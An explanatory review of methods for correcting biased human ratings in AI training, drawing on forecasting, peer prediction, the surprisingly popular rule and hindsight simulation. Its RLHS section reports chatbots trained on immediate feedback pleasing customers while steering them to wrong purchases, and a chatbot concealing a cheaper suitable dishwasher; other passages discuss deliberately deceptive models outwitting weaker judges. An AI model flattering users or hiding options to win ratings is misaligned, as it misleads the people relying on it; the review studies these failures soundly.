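The statement removed 91% of the exaggeration in the first study and 37% in the second. Some of these people may have knowingly exaggerated their generosity, while others may have sincerely overestimated it. The experiments don't separate these explanations, but if many people were sincere, incentives might also reduce some kinds of optimism by making people think harder. However, people know more about their own likely behaviour than a rater knows about whether an answer is true.

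One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments tested the payments without telling participants that honesty pays. Participants said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and saw their truth-serum score after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that people can learn from the scores alone.

The tests closest to ordinary rating measure effort. In a 2025 study by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles the researchers had selected. Before guessing, they could do an extra, unpaid task to draw a marble from the selected box. People who bet on the correct answer did the most extra tasks, those who bet on other people's answers did fewer, and those with fixed pay did the fewest. Doing more tasks made guesses more accurate. The researchers fully explained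 the payments and did not hint that honesty was the best strategy.

Payments that depend on other people's answers can also improve forecasts. In a 2021 trial by Karger and colleagues, 1,284 people made ten forecasts each. Those whose pay depended on predicting the forecasts of a skilled team were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive for accuracy. They were slightly less accurate than those whose pay depended on the actual outcomes, but this difference was not significant. However, the skilled team's forecasts may have been a good substitute for the truth, and ratings from ordinary raters who share a bias would be a worse one.

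Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using these mechanisms yet, mainly because participants find them hard to understand. Results are inconsistent even for the simpler ones. In another 2025 study, a rule very similar to the bets on other people's answers made no difference to honesty.

### Recent work on AI training

Zhang and colleagues address a problem with earlier mechanisms, which make honesty the best strategy only on average. If a developer pays a bonus for scores above a cut-off, raters may prefer a strategy with a lower average score but a better chance of a very high one. In the peer truth serum example, raters earn the top payment when they both say "bad". An honest rater earns it on 4% of outputs, while a rater who always says "bad" earns it on 10%.

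Zhang and colleagues' stricter standard requires that, for any cut-off, honest rating gives at least as good a chance of scoring above it as any other strategy. Any mechanism whose scores fall within a fixed range can meet this standard by turning the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize, but this adds a lot of luck. For yes-or-no questions, they propose an alternative called enforced agreement, which fixes how many times each answer can count. If the limit is five of each and a rater calls seven of ten outputs good, the mechanism changes two of those seven at random to "bad" before scoring, so raters gain nothing by overusing the more common answer. They tested how strongly scores respond to effort, not whether real raters become more honest.

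*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a platform that rewards raters with influence instead of money. Each rater gives a probability that one of two answers is better, and the platform trains its model on a weighted average of these probabilities. Once the correct answer is known, the platform adjusts each rater's weight according to their accuracy. In one example, raters judge two statements about traffic, which the platform later checks against road sensors.

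Hao and Duan prove that their method makes honesty the best strategy for raters. They also prove that the total shortfall compared with the most accurate rater grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall after 10,000 rounds is about a tenth of what it is after 100. But if all the raters are equally biased in the same direction, changing their weights can't remove the bias. The method also needs correct answers, which many questions to chatbots don't have. Their experiments measured the performance of language models fine-tuned using real-world datasets and did not test whether people rate more honestly.

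Language models can also take the raters' place. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score models' answers without any human raters. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The second model's score is:

score = log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

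If seeing the second answer raises the probability of the first from 20% to 40%, the second model scores log 2, or 0.69. Qiu and colleagues used these scores to choose better and worse answers for training an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. The new training restored most of the model's lost truthfulness, even though the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters.

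The scores also worked when the models being tested were over 100 times larger than the expert. By contrast, language models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the answers came from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a well-informed answer helps predict less informed ones, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

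That advantage can disappear if the answers contain little detail. The misled and careful raters described earlier reported only "good" or "bad". If 90% of the other raters were misled, this score would average 0.47 for a misled rater and 0.27 for a careful one. Qiu and colleagues also prove that a large and varied pool of models can make honesty approximately the best strategy, even if the models start with different expectations. Their honest answers may still be wrong, since models trained on similar data may share mistakes.

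## What can be borrowed from the correction of biased forecasts?

Forecasting researchers can correct optimism that every forecaster shares, because they can eventually compare the forecasts with what happened. Developers can do the same when a rating predicts something they can check later, such as whether advice will work. If they can't check, they can ask raters to predict each other's answers, which sometimes reveals that a minority is right. Neither approach helps when a rating only expresses what the rater values.

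### Adjusting an average forecast

Economists have a simple correction for a biased panel of forecasters. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, call it the bias-adjusted mean:

corrected forecast = α + β × average forecast

An analyst compares past average forecasts with what happened and finds the intercept α and slope β of the line that fits best. Suppose people who ask a chatbot for advice predict how many hours it will save them. When they predicted 10 hours on average, it saved 6, and when they predicted 20, it saved 11. The line through these points has α = 1 and β = 0.5, so the analyst corrects a new average prediction of 14 hours to 8.

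The intercept α corrects for the average of people's biases, however much those biases differ, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate each person's bias. This is useful because forecasters and raters come and go. But if the most optimistic people leave, the old α will correct too much.

The slope also corrects for noise, much as partial pooling does for individual raters. If each forecast contains as much random variation as signal, the best slope is 0.8 for an average of four forecasts and 0.99 for an average of 100.

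In simulations with a stable panel, the adjusted mean beat the plain average in every set-up except one, in which the forecasts were unbiased and the plain average was ideal. In that set-up, the adjusted mean had a mean squared error up to 5% higher. Capistrán and Timmermann then used real forecasts of 14 economic variables from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. One version of their method adjusted the average only when this improved the fit enough. It did better than the plain average for about half of the variables, including consumer prices and unemployment. Methods that estimated a separate weight for each forecaster by regression did worse than the plain average.

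*Corrected Forecast Combinations* reports similar success with the same survey. Correcting the average forecast for the predictable part of its error, with a coefficient of about 0.5, often improved accuracy. This was a robust starting point across periods that included the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Recalibrating probabilities

Probabilities need a different scale, because subtracting 20 percentage points from a forecast of 10% would give a negative number. Analysts can use log-odds instead, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)):

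log-odds(corrected) = a + b × log-odds(forecast)

The intercept a moves every forecast in the same direction, so it can correct optimism or pessimism. The slope b moves forecasts towards 50% if it is below 1 and away from 50% if it is above 1.

| Forecast | Intercept −0.85, slope 1 | Intercept 0, slope 0.5 | Intercept 0, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 40% | 16% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
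| 70% | 50% | 60% | 84% |
| 90% | 79% | 75% | 99% |

The first correction suits optimistic forecasters, and the second suits overconfident ones, whose high forecasts are too high and whose low forecasts are too low. An analyst needs outcomes for both high and low forecasts to tell the two kinds of forecaster apart. If events forecast at 70% happen half the time, the forecasters may be optimistic, or their forecasts may be unrelated to the outcomes. Events they forecast at 30% would happen about 15% of the time if they are optimistic, and half the time if their forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes.

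The correction also needs a fair number of outcomes. If 50 out of 100 events forecast at 70% happen, and the slope is known to be 1, the intercept has a standard error of 0.2, so the true frequency could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%.

A single intercept for all answers wouldn't change their order, so for AI training the developer would need a separate intercept for each kind of answer. Suppose raters give optimistic advice an 80% chance of working and candid advice a 65% chance, but the optimistic advice actually works 60% of the time and the candid advice 65%. The intercepts are −0.98 and 0 in log-odds, and after correction the candid advice scores higher.

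### When is it right to push forecasts away from 50%?

Pushing an average forecast away from 50%, known as extremizing, often makes it more accurate, but it doesn't correct optimism. If events forecast at 70% happen half the time, doubling the log-odds raises the forecast to 84%, increasing the error. Adding an intercept of −0.85 to the original log-odds lowers the forecast to 50%.

Extremizing is meant to solve a different problem, the loss of information when averaging forecasters who know different things. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each should put the chance that it has two heads at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they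 saw different flips, they have twice as much evidence between them, and the combined forecast should be 4/5, the result of doubling the log-odds of 2/3.

The two forecasts are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from them alone whether to extremize. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar also assume that each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events the forecaster gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and treat bias as a separate problem.

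*Partial Information Framework* (2015) suggests removing bias before combining forecasts. The order can change the result. Suppose two forecasters have separate evidence about an event that normally happens half the time. Both say 70%, and both are too optimistic by 0.85 in log-odds. Correcting each forecast to 50% and then combining them gives 50%. Combining them first, by adding their log-odds, gives 84%, and subtracting 0.85 then lowers the result only to 70%.

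The adjustment can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) points out that analysts should push a forecast away from the event's usual frequency, which may not be 50%. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the combined forecast should be higher. If two forecasters with independent evidence both said 30%, it should be 42%. Doubling the log-odds of the average forecast would instead lower it to 16%.

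Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain how much to extremize. Each forecaster starts from the usual frequency and then adjusts for their own evidence. Averaging the forecasts gives too much weight to that common starting point, and extremizing removes the excess. The more evidence the forecasters share, the less reason there is to extremize, and it can even be right to move the average closer to the usual frequency. That is also right when forecasters are overconfident.

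Raters who read the same chatbot answer share most of their evidence, so a developer has little reason to extremize their average (push it further from the midpoint). The case for extremizing would be stronger if the raters had different evidence, for example if one had run a program and another had checked its logic by hand.

### Splitting errors into bias, information and noise

A forecaster can improve by becoming less biased, learning more or being more consistent. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces the BIN model, which estimates how much each of these contributes to an improvement.

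They illustrate bias, information and noise with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters predict whether both tosses will be heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%. One who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. One who sees the first toss says 0% or 50% depending on the result, which reflects information. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also says 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

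The full model assumes that an event happens if a hidden variable Z is above zero, and that each forecaster has an imperfect impression of Z:

bias = average impression − average Z

information = covariance between the impression and Z

noise = variance of the impression − information

The analyst needs outcomes for many events, because a single event offers no good way to separate bias from noise. The model also assumes that forecasters are unaware of their bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for both.

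Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people forecast political and economic events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate to join the European Union by the end of 2011. The researchers worded every outcome so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo.

Forecasters overestimated the chance of change. For people who worked alone without training, the bias was 0.46 (95% credible interval 0.29 to 0.65). In the model, someone with this bias but no information or noise would assign a 33% chance to changes that happen 19% of the time.

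The organisers tried training people in probabilistic reasoning and putting them in teams. Each year they also grouped the most accurate 2%, called superforecasters, to work together. All three methods improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise, even though the training warned people about overconfidence, confirmation bias and ignoring base rates. Trained individuals had a bias of 0.45, almost the same as untrained ones.

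The superforecasters had an estimated bias of −0.09, compared with 0.22 for ordinary trained teams. But the superforecasters were selected for their accuracy, so this doesn't show that working together removed the bias. Warning raters about flattery might have a similar effect to the training, making their ratings more accurate by making them more consistent, while the preference for flattery remains. A developer could detect this with the BIN model, but only if they knew how the rated answers had turned out.

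*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, compared ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, as theory predicts. Prediction markets, where people trade bets on events, and Bayesian methods also reduced bias and made better use of information.

### The surprisingly popular rule

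Most of these methods need outcomes, but Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to overrule a mistaken majority without them. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say "yes", because they know it is a large and historic city. They expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say "yes". "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than people predicted, and the rule chooses "no".

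The same could happen with chatbot answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an optimistic answer to a candid one, but on average they expect 75% to prefer it. The candid answer gets 40% of the votes, more than the 25% raters expected, so it is surprisingly popular and the rule chooses it.

An example shows why the answer that gets more votes than raters predicted should be the better one. Suppose raters know that an optimistic answer gets 90% of the votes when it is better and 60% when it isn't. Before reading closely, they give it a 57% chance of being better. Those who end up preferring it become more confident in it and predict that 80% of raters will choose it. Those who prefer the candid answer predict 67%. If the candid answer is better, the average prediction is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 67%, or about 75%. The optimistic answer actually gets 60%, the lower of the two possible shares, and this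 shortfall shows that the candid answer is better.

Prelec and colleagues prove that with enough ideally rational people, the rule always picks the answer best supported by the available evidence. They also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can do this. On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence.

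The guesses of art prices are the closest example of a shared directional bias. Art professionals and students guessed the prices of 90 works, and both groups guessed too low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias by calling a work expensive when about 25% of people did.

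Individually, these people weren't necessarily wrong to guess low, since expensive works are rare. But a vote counts this shared knowledge once for each person. Raters may have a similar problem if each reasonably assumes that a confident answer is probably right, and few have other evidence.

### When does the rule fail?

The rule works only if a minority of raters has better information. If 95% of raters believe a confident wrong answer and expect 95% to choose it, their predictions don't help identify the error. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer best supported by the evidence can still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

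The rule also requires raters to predict each other well. In the earlier example, 60% preferred the optimistic answer and raters expected 75% to do so. If the optimistic answer really were better and raters overestimated how much other people like good news, the numbers would be the same and the rule would choose the worse answer. A developer could check for this by testing raters' predictions on pairs where the better answer is known.

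If people have no idea how others will vote, they may predict an even split. The rule then chooses the majority's answer, so it neither helps nor hurts. Something like this seems to have happened with the general-knowledge questions. Average predictions were between 40% and 60% for 81% of those questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. The rule reduced errors by only 14% on the general-knowledge questions, compared with 48% for state capitals.

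Raters who care about the result could also cheat by predicting a low share for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the Bayesian truth serum's payments to discourage this.

The cost of hiring enough raters may be a bigger obstacle in AI training. With ten raters, the share who choose the optimistic answer has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, as large as the gap between 60% and 75%. It takes about 43 raters to make the gap twice the standard error, but many preference datasets have only one or a few raters per pair of answers. A developer could pool similar pairs, such as all those where one answer is more optimistic, but would then learn only whether raters overrate optimism on average.

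### Pivoting

Asa Palley and Jack Soll's method, called pivoting, applies a similar idea to numbers. It asks raters for an estimate and for a prediction of the average estimate. The simplest version then moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the gap between them:

corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

Suppose an answer deserves a 4 out of 7 but sounds like a 6. Raters give equal weight to this first impression, which they all share, and to their own checking, which points to 4 on average, so their average rating is 5. When they predict the other ratings, they know that everyone had the same first impression, and they use their own rating as their best guess about what other people's checks will show. Their average prediction is therefore halfway between 6 and 5, or 5.5, and pivoting gives 5 + (5 − 5.5) = 4.5.

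This removes half the error. A developer who knew that raters gave half the weight to their own checking could divide the gap by 0.5 before adding it and get exactly 4. But pivoting works only if raters realise that others had the same impression. If they all predict that the average will be 5, the estimate stays at 5.

### Feedback after the outcome is known

A rating is partly a forecast when its accuracy depends on what happens later. Someone who gives a chatbot's investment advice 5 out of 5 is predicting that the advice will turn out well. Developers could wait for the outcome and ask the rater again, but this takes time, and letting people act on bad advice may harm them.

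Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), has four steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to do.
2. A language model, called the world model, simulates what happens as a result.
3. A judge who has seen the outcome compares two such interactions.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons.

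With immediate feedback, a chatbot can raise its rating by making the customer expect a better outcome. With hindsight feedback, the world model predicts the outcome without seeing the conversation, so exaggeration doesn't help unless it leads to a better decision. This holds even if the world model is inaccurate. But the method doesn't remove the world model's own biases. A world model that is too optimistic about a product would still reward chatbots for recommending it.

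Language models simulated everything in the training data, with Llama-3.1-70B acting as the customer, the world model and the judge. The researchers generated 10,000 training comparisons for each of three settings (shopping, restaurants and online courses). The chatbot could see a table of each option's features, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer scored 0 for choosing nothing and −1 for choosing an option that didn't meet their requirement. Otherwise, they scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price they paid.

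The table shows the results for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, in the shopping setting. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Customers' rating | Customers' actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by Llama-2-7B itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost completely satisfied but usually bought the wrong thing. Hindsight feedback lowered their ratings but made them better off, even when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

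The study with 200 real shoppers, described earlier, tested chatbots after this training. The average benefit was 0.43 with the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback and −0.16 with the other. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 23% for the first and 64% for the second. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with actual benefit only for the first chatbot, so hindsight training made these ratings more informative.

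The effects carried over to other tasks, although the researchers trained these models only on shopping tasks. On one set of questions that tests for made-up facts, accuracy rose from 41% to 52% after hindsight training and fell to 38% after training on immediate feedback. The model's tendency to shift its answers to suit a user's stated preferences changed less.

As a check on the simulated judge, groups of 30 people compared chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. The majority agreed with the language model's choice in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is good evidence for simple shopping decisions, but ten scenarios are too few to reveal occasional disagreements.

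The outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a fact in the product table, so the world model didn't have to predict much. Simulating how a medical treatment or a career change turns out would be far harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated processes will need other forms of simulation.

Hindsight feedback can still reward a chatbot for hiding better options when judges see only part of the outcome. In one reported failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one did. In most of the experiments, the simulated customer learned only about the product they bought, so a customer who paid $950 would have found that the dishwasher had adjustable racks and been satisfied.

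### Outcomes can mislead too

People may judge advice unfairly once they know how things turned out. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells 100 people that a treatment has a 70% chance of working. The treatment will fail for about 30 of them, and some may give the chatbot a low rating because they feel it should have predicted the failure. Developers can avoid this by scoring the chatbot's stated probability against the outcomes instead of asking people to rate the advice.

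Outcomes are also noisy, because whether advice succeeds depends partly on luck. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses simulations to compare outcomes with crowd forecasts as training signals. Outcomes had more variance but less bias, and the more biased the crowd was, the fewer events were needed for outcomes to become the better signal.

Suppose a kind of advice works half the time. The share of successes in n cases then has a standard error of 0.5/√n. If raters say the advice works 70% of the time, the success rate observed in seven cases is typically more accurate than their estimate. If they say 55%, it takes more than 100 cases to do better. Outcomes are therefore most useful where developers suspect that raters are strongly optimistic, even if they can follow up only a few answers.

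### Ratings that no outcome can check

No later event can show whether a funny poem was better than a sad one, or whether a chatbot should have comforted someone instead of challenging them. Developers can ask people again a month later, and a change of mind may be worth knowing about, but the second answer is also a judgment, and the person's mood or values may have changed since the first.

The surprisingly popular rule doesn't require a known outcome, and Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for questions such as artistic merit. This makes sense if experts can see merit that most people miss, but it is risky for plain preferences. If 60% of people prefer a funny poem to a sad one, but people expected 75% to, the rule would choose the sad poem because it was more popular than expected, even though this shows only that people misjudged each other's taste.

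### Has anyone tried these methods on reward-model data?

No one seems to have published a test of the bias-adjusted mean, log-odds recalibration, the BIN model, the surprisingly popular rule or pivoting on the human judgments used to train reward models. RLHS comes closest in purpose, but it collects a new kind of feedback instead of correcting existing ratings.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the BIN model to language models trained to forecast events with different scoring rules as rewards. Training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, increased information the most. Another rule reduced bias the most, and two of the rules made the forecasts noisier. The choice of reward therefore affects which kind of error shrinks, but these models learned from events with known outcomes, not from raters.

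A first test of the surprisingly popular rule on raters would be fairly cheap. Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers choose between a correction of a common misconception and a persuasive argument for the misconception. A developer could repeat this with several dozen raters per pair, ask each to predict how many others will choose the persuasive argument, and check whether the rule picks the correct answer more often than a majority vote does.

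## How can bias be told apart from legitimate disagreement?

Developers can separate careless ratings from considered ones by checking whether raters stand by their judgments. It is much harder to tell a steady bias from a steady difference in values, because both produce consistent ratings. The most useful tests correct a fact or change a single feature of an answer.

Suppose raters score how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, and one rater scores everything 15 points higher than the others. This rater may use the scale differently, so that their 65 means what other people mean by 50, or they may object more strongly to harm. The developer should subtract the 15 points in the first case, but doing so in the second would erase the rater's opinion. The ratings fit both explanations equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this kind of ambiguity exists for behaviour in general.

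Prompts that nobody disputes help a little in telling the two apart. *PluriHarms* gave its raters a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a question about child trafficking as an example of 100. A rater who still gave the weather question a 15 would be using the scale differently, since nobody thinks it harmful. But a rater who placed both examples correctly and scored everything in between higher than other people could either be using the scale differently or see more harm in those prompts.

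Agreement between raters doesn't rule out bias. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They point out that raters can agree because they all misread the instructions in the same way. They also list five sources of trouble that can look alike in the data but may need different remedies: error, ambiguity, impossible tasks, subjectivity and the rater's identity. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, distinguish legitimate variation from error by whether raters have valid reasons for their labels.

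### Asking the same question again

The simplest test is to show raters some items twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) recommends doing this alongside the usual measures of agreement between raters. It found that raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks, according to *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement.

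Having a rater score the same item twice can reveal guessing, inattention or an opinion made up on the spot. But ordinary noise also causes some inconsistency. If a rater has a settled opinion and their scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points, two scores for the same item will differ by 15 points or more 29% of the time.

Raters can be individually consistent and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, and no score changed by more than one point. Yet agreement between raters about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect. Much of this disagreement probably came from stable differences in how raters judged the answers, though the repeats don't show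 whether those differences were biases.

Changes in a rater's answers may also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role, then repeat the task months later. The reader put the boundaries in much the same places but changed the labels. The two sets of labels followed much the same sequence, offset by one step, so the changes weren't random. This was only one reader, but the result suggests that someone who fails a repeat test may still have had a real opinion.

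Reversing the order of two answers exposes a preference for whichever comes first. A rater who always picks the first answer will contradict themselves on every reversed pair. Rewording an item shows whether a judgment depends on phrasing that shouldn't matter.

A consistent bias can pass all these tests. A rater who always prefers the more confident answer will choose it again next month, and will still choose it if the two answers swap positions. Rewording can reveal this bias only if the developer changes the suspect feature, for example by stating the same facts more confidently. Someone must then decide whether the feature should matter, which is easier to judge for undue confidence than for warmth.

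### Do different groups read the question the same way?

Psychometricians call a measure invariant if it works the same way for different groups of people. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can apply their own meaning consistently, so showing a rater the same item twice won't reveal the difference.

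Analysts can test for differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes this as checking whether an item works differently for groups of equal ability. With raters, the analyst matches the groups on how high they usually score answers, then looks for items on which they still differ. Suppose group B scores most chatbot answers 10 points higher than group A, but scores answers about bereavement 30 points higher. The extra 20 points suggest that the groups judge those answers by different standards, perhaps because group B takes "helpful" to mean comforting.

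Matching the groups removes any difference that applies to every item, so this test can't explain the rater who scores everything 15 points higher. The test also requires a sound basis for matching. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares versions of the same AI benchmark in different languages, and matching was an obstacle there because the language itself affects how well models do overall. Even a clear result shows only that two groups differ, and the cause could be a bias, a misreading or a difference in values.

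Interviews can help show why raters disagree. If raters explain that they read "helpful" in different ways, the developer should rewrite the question. If they read it the same way and still disagree, they may have different values, in which case Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalised models may be appropriate. But people can report only the influences they notice. In the debate experiment described earlier, most judges could not tell which side had used a rhetorical trick.

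### Does a judgment survive a second look?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked raters to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and to explain each label. The raters then judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense. The dataset contains 7,732 of these judgments, covering 1,933 explanations for 500 items. A label is probably a mistake if the rater who gave it later rejects their own explanation. If raters accept good explanations for two different labels, the item may have more than one defensible answer.

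Raters may agree more when they score the same texts again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their first scores were only weakly correlated with each other, but their second scores had a correlation of 0.68. Each person's second scores matched the other's more closely than they matched their own first scores, which suggests that much of the original disagreement did not reflect settled opinions. However, they had initially differed by more than 50 points on some of these texts, and gaps that large tend to shrink on a second attempt by chance alone.

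A more direct test is to correct a fact and see whether the rater's score changes. A rater who liked an answer because they believed its central claim should lower their score on learning that the claim is false, while one who liked its warmth may not. Liang and colleagues' shopping study worked in much this way, and buyers rated one chatbot much lower once they had learned whether their products met their needs.

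This test works only if the developer knows the facts. Asking raters to research the facts may not help, because people in Recchia and colleagues' study became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after researching them.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues use consistency tests to sort ratings into four types, each of which calls for different treatment.

| Type | What it is | Typical sign | What to do |
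|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone with no real opinion | Widely different scores for the same item | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | An opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores that change with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A product of the form or of confusion about the task | Scores that make no sense, such as a high score for an answer that just repeats the question | Fix the form or screen raters |
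| Genuine preference | An opinion the rater really holds | Stable scores | Use it for training |

The idea of non-attitudes comes from Philip Converse's 1964 study of public opinion. Many people in the study gave essentially random answers when asked the same political questions months apart.

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for inconsistency in PRISM, the dataset of 100-point ratings that Raj used to test PEBS. Of 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, 136 (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of the 136 contained identical answers, and people can reasonably score different answers differently. In 44 pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same.

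The researchers classified these 44 cases by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and they take this as support for their categories. However, they classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so their method largely explains the pattern. They also examined only inconsistent cases, so the results don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

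*PluriHarms* has no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar ones. They considered three pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they expected raters to find one prompt more harmful than the other.

| Pairs | Strongly inconsistent response | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Scores more than 30 points apart | 16.7% |
| Not equivalent | The milder prompt scored more than 15 points higher | 7.9% |

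Of the 673 comparisons, 11.6% were strongly inconsistent. In the most extreme case, someone gave a 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a 0 to another. The paper also reports a broader rate of 35.7%, but this counts all 240 gaps of at least 15 points. By the definitions in its appendix, about 106 of them were in the direction the researchers expected.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters may have disagreed. The two reactor prompts had average scores of 80 and 65, so some people may have seen a real difference between them.

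### Are strict raters really more consistent?

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that raters who seemed more consistent judged prompts more harshly. They grouped the *PluriHarms* prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of the rater's scores in random sets of prompts of the same size

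A ratio of 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as among random prompts. The more consistent half of raters, those with lower ratios, scored prompts an average of 13.2 points higher for harm than the other half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts about harm more lenient. Raters' demographic and psychological traits barely predicted their inconsistency, so developers could not use those traits to screen for it.

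Part of this result could be a ceiling effect, because raters who give many scores near 100 have little room to vary. Dividing by the variance of each rater's own scores controls for some differences in how people use the scale. If one rater spreads their scores half as widely as another but otherwise agrees, both get the same ratio. But this may not fully correct for a ceiling, which compresses only the high scores.

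Suppose a rater gives the five prompts in a serious theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and the five in a mild theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The ratio for each theme is 0.20. A second rater scores every prompt 30 points higher, capped at 100, so the serious prompts get 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100. The ratio for that theme falls to 0.03, although the second rater is no more consistent than the first. The ratio for the mild theme rises to 0.33, so the second rater's average ratio falls only slightly, to 0.18. The average would fall further if more themes were serious. The paper's control therefore reduces the ceiling effect but doesn't rule it out.

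A bigger problem may be that the ratio counts careful distinctions as inconsistency. Suppose five prompts about child safety range from innocent to dangerous, and a careful rater scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another rater gives 90 to anything that mentions children. The second rater's scores don't vary within the theme, so that rater looks both stricter and more consistent. The correlation of −0.65 could partly reflect how finely people distinguish between prompts. Having people score the same prompts twice would avoid this problem.

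According to the paper, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure probably combines the two. Flips should also be more common in this dataset than in most, because its designers deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

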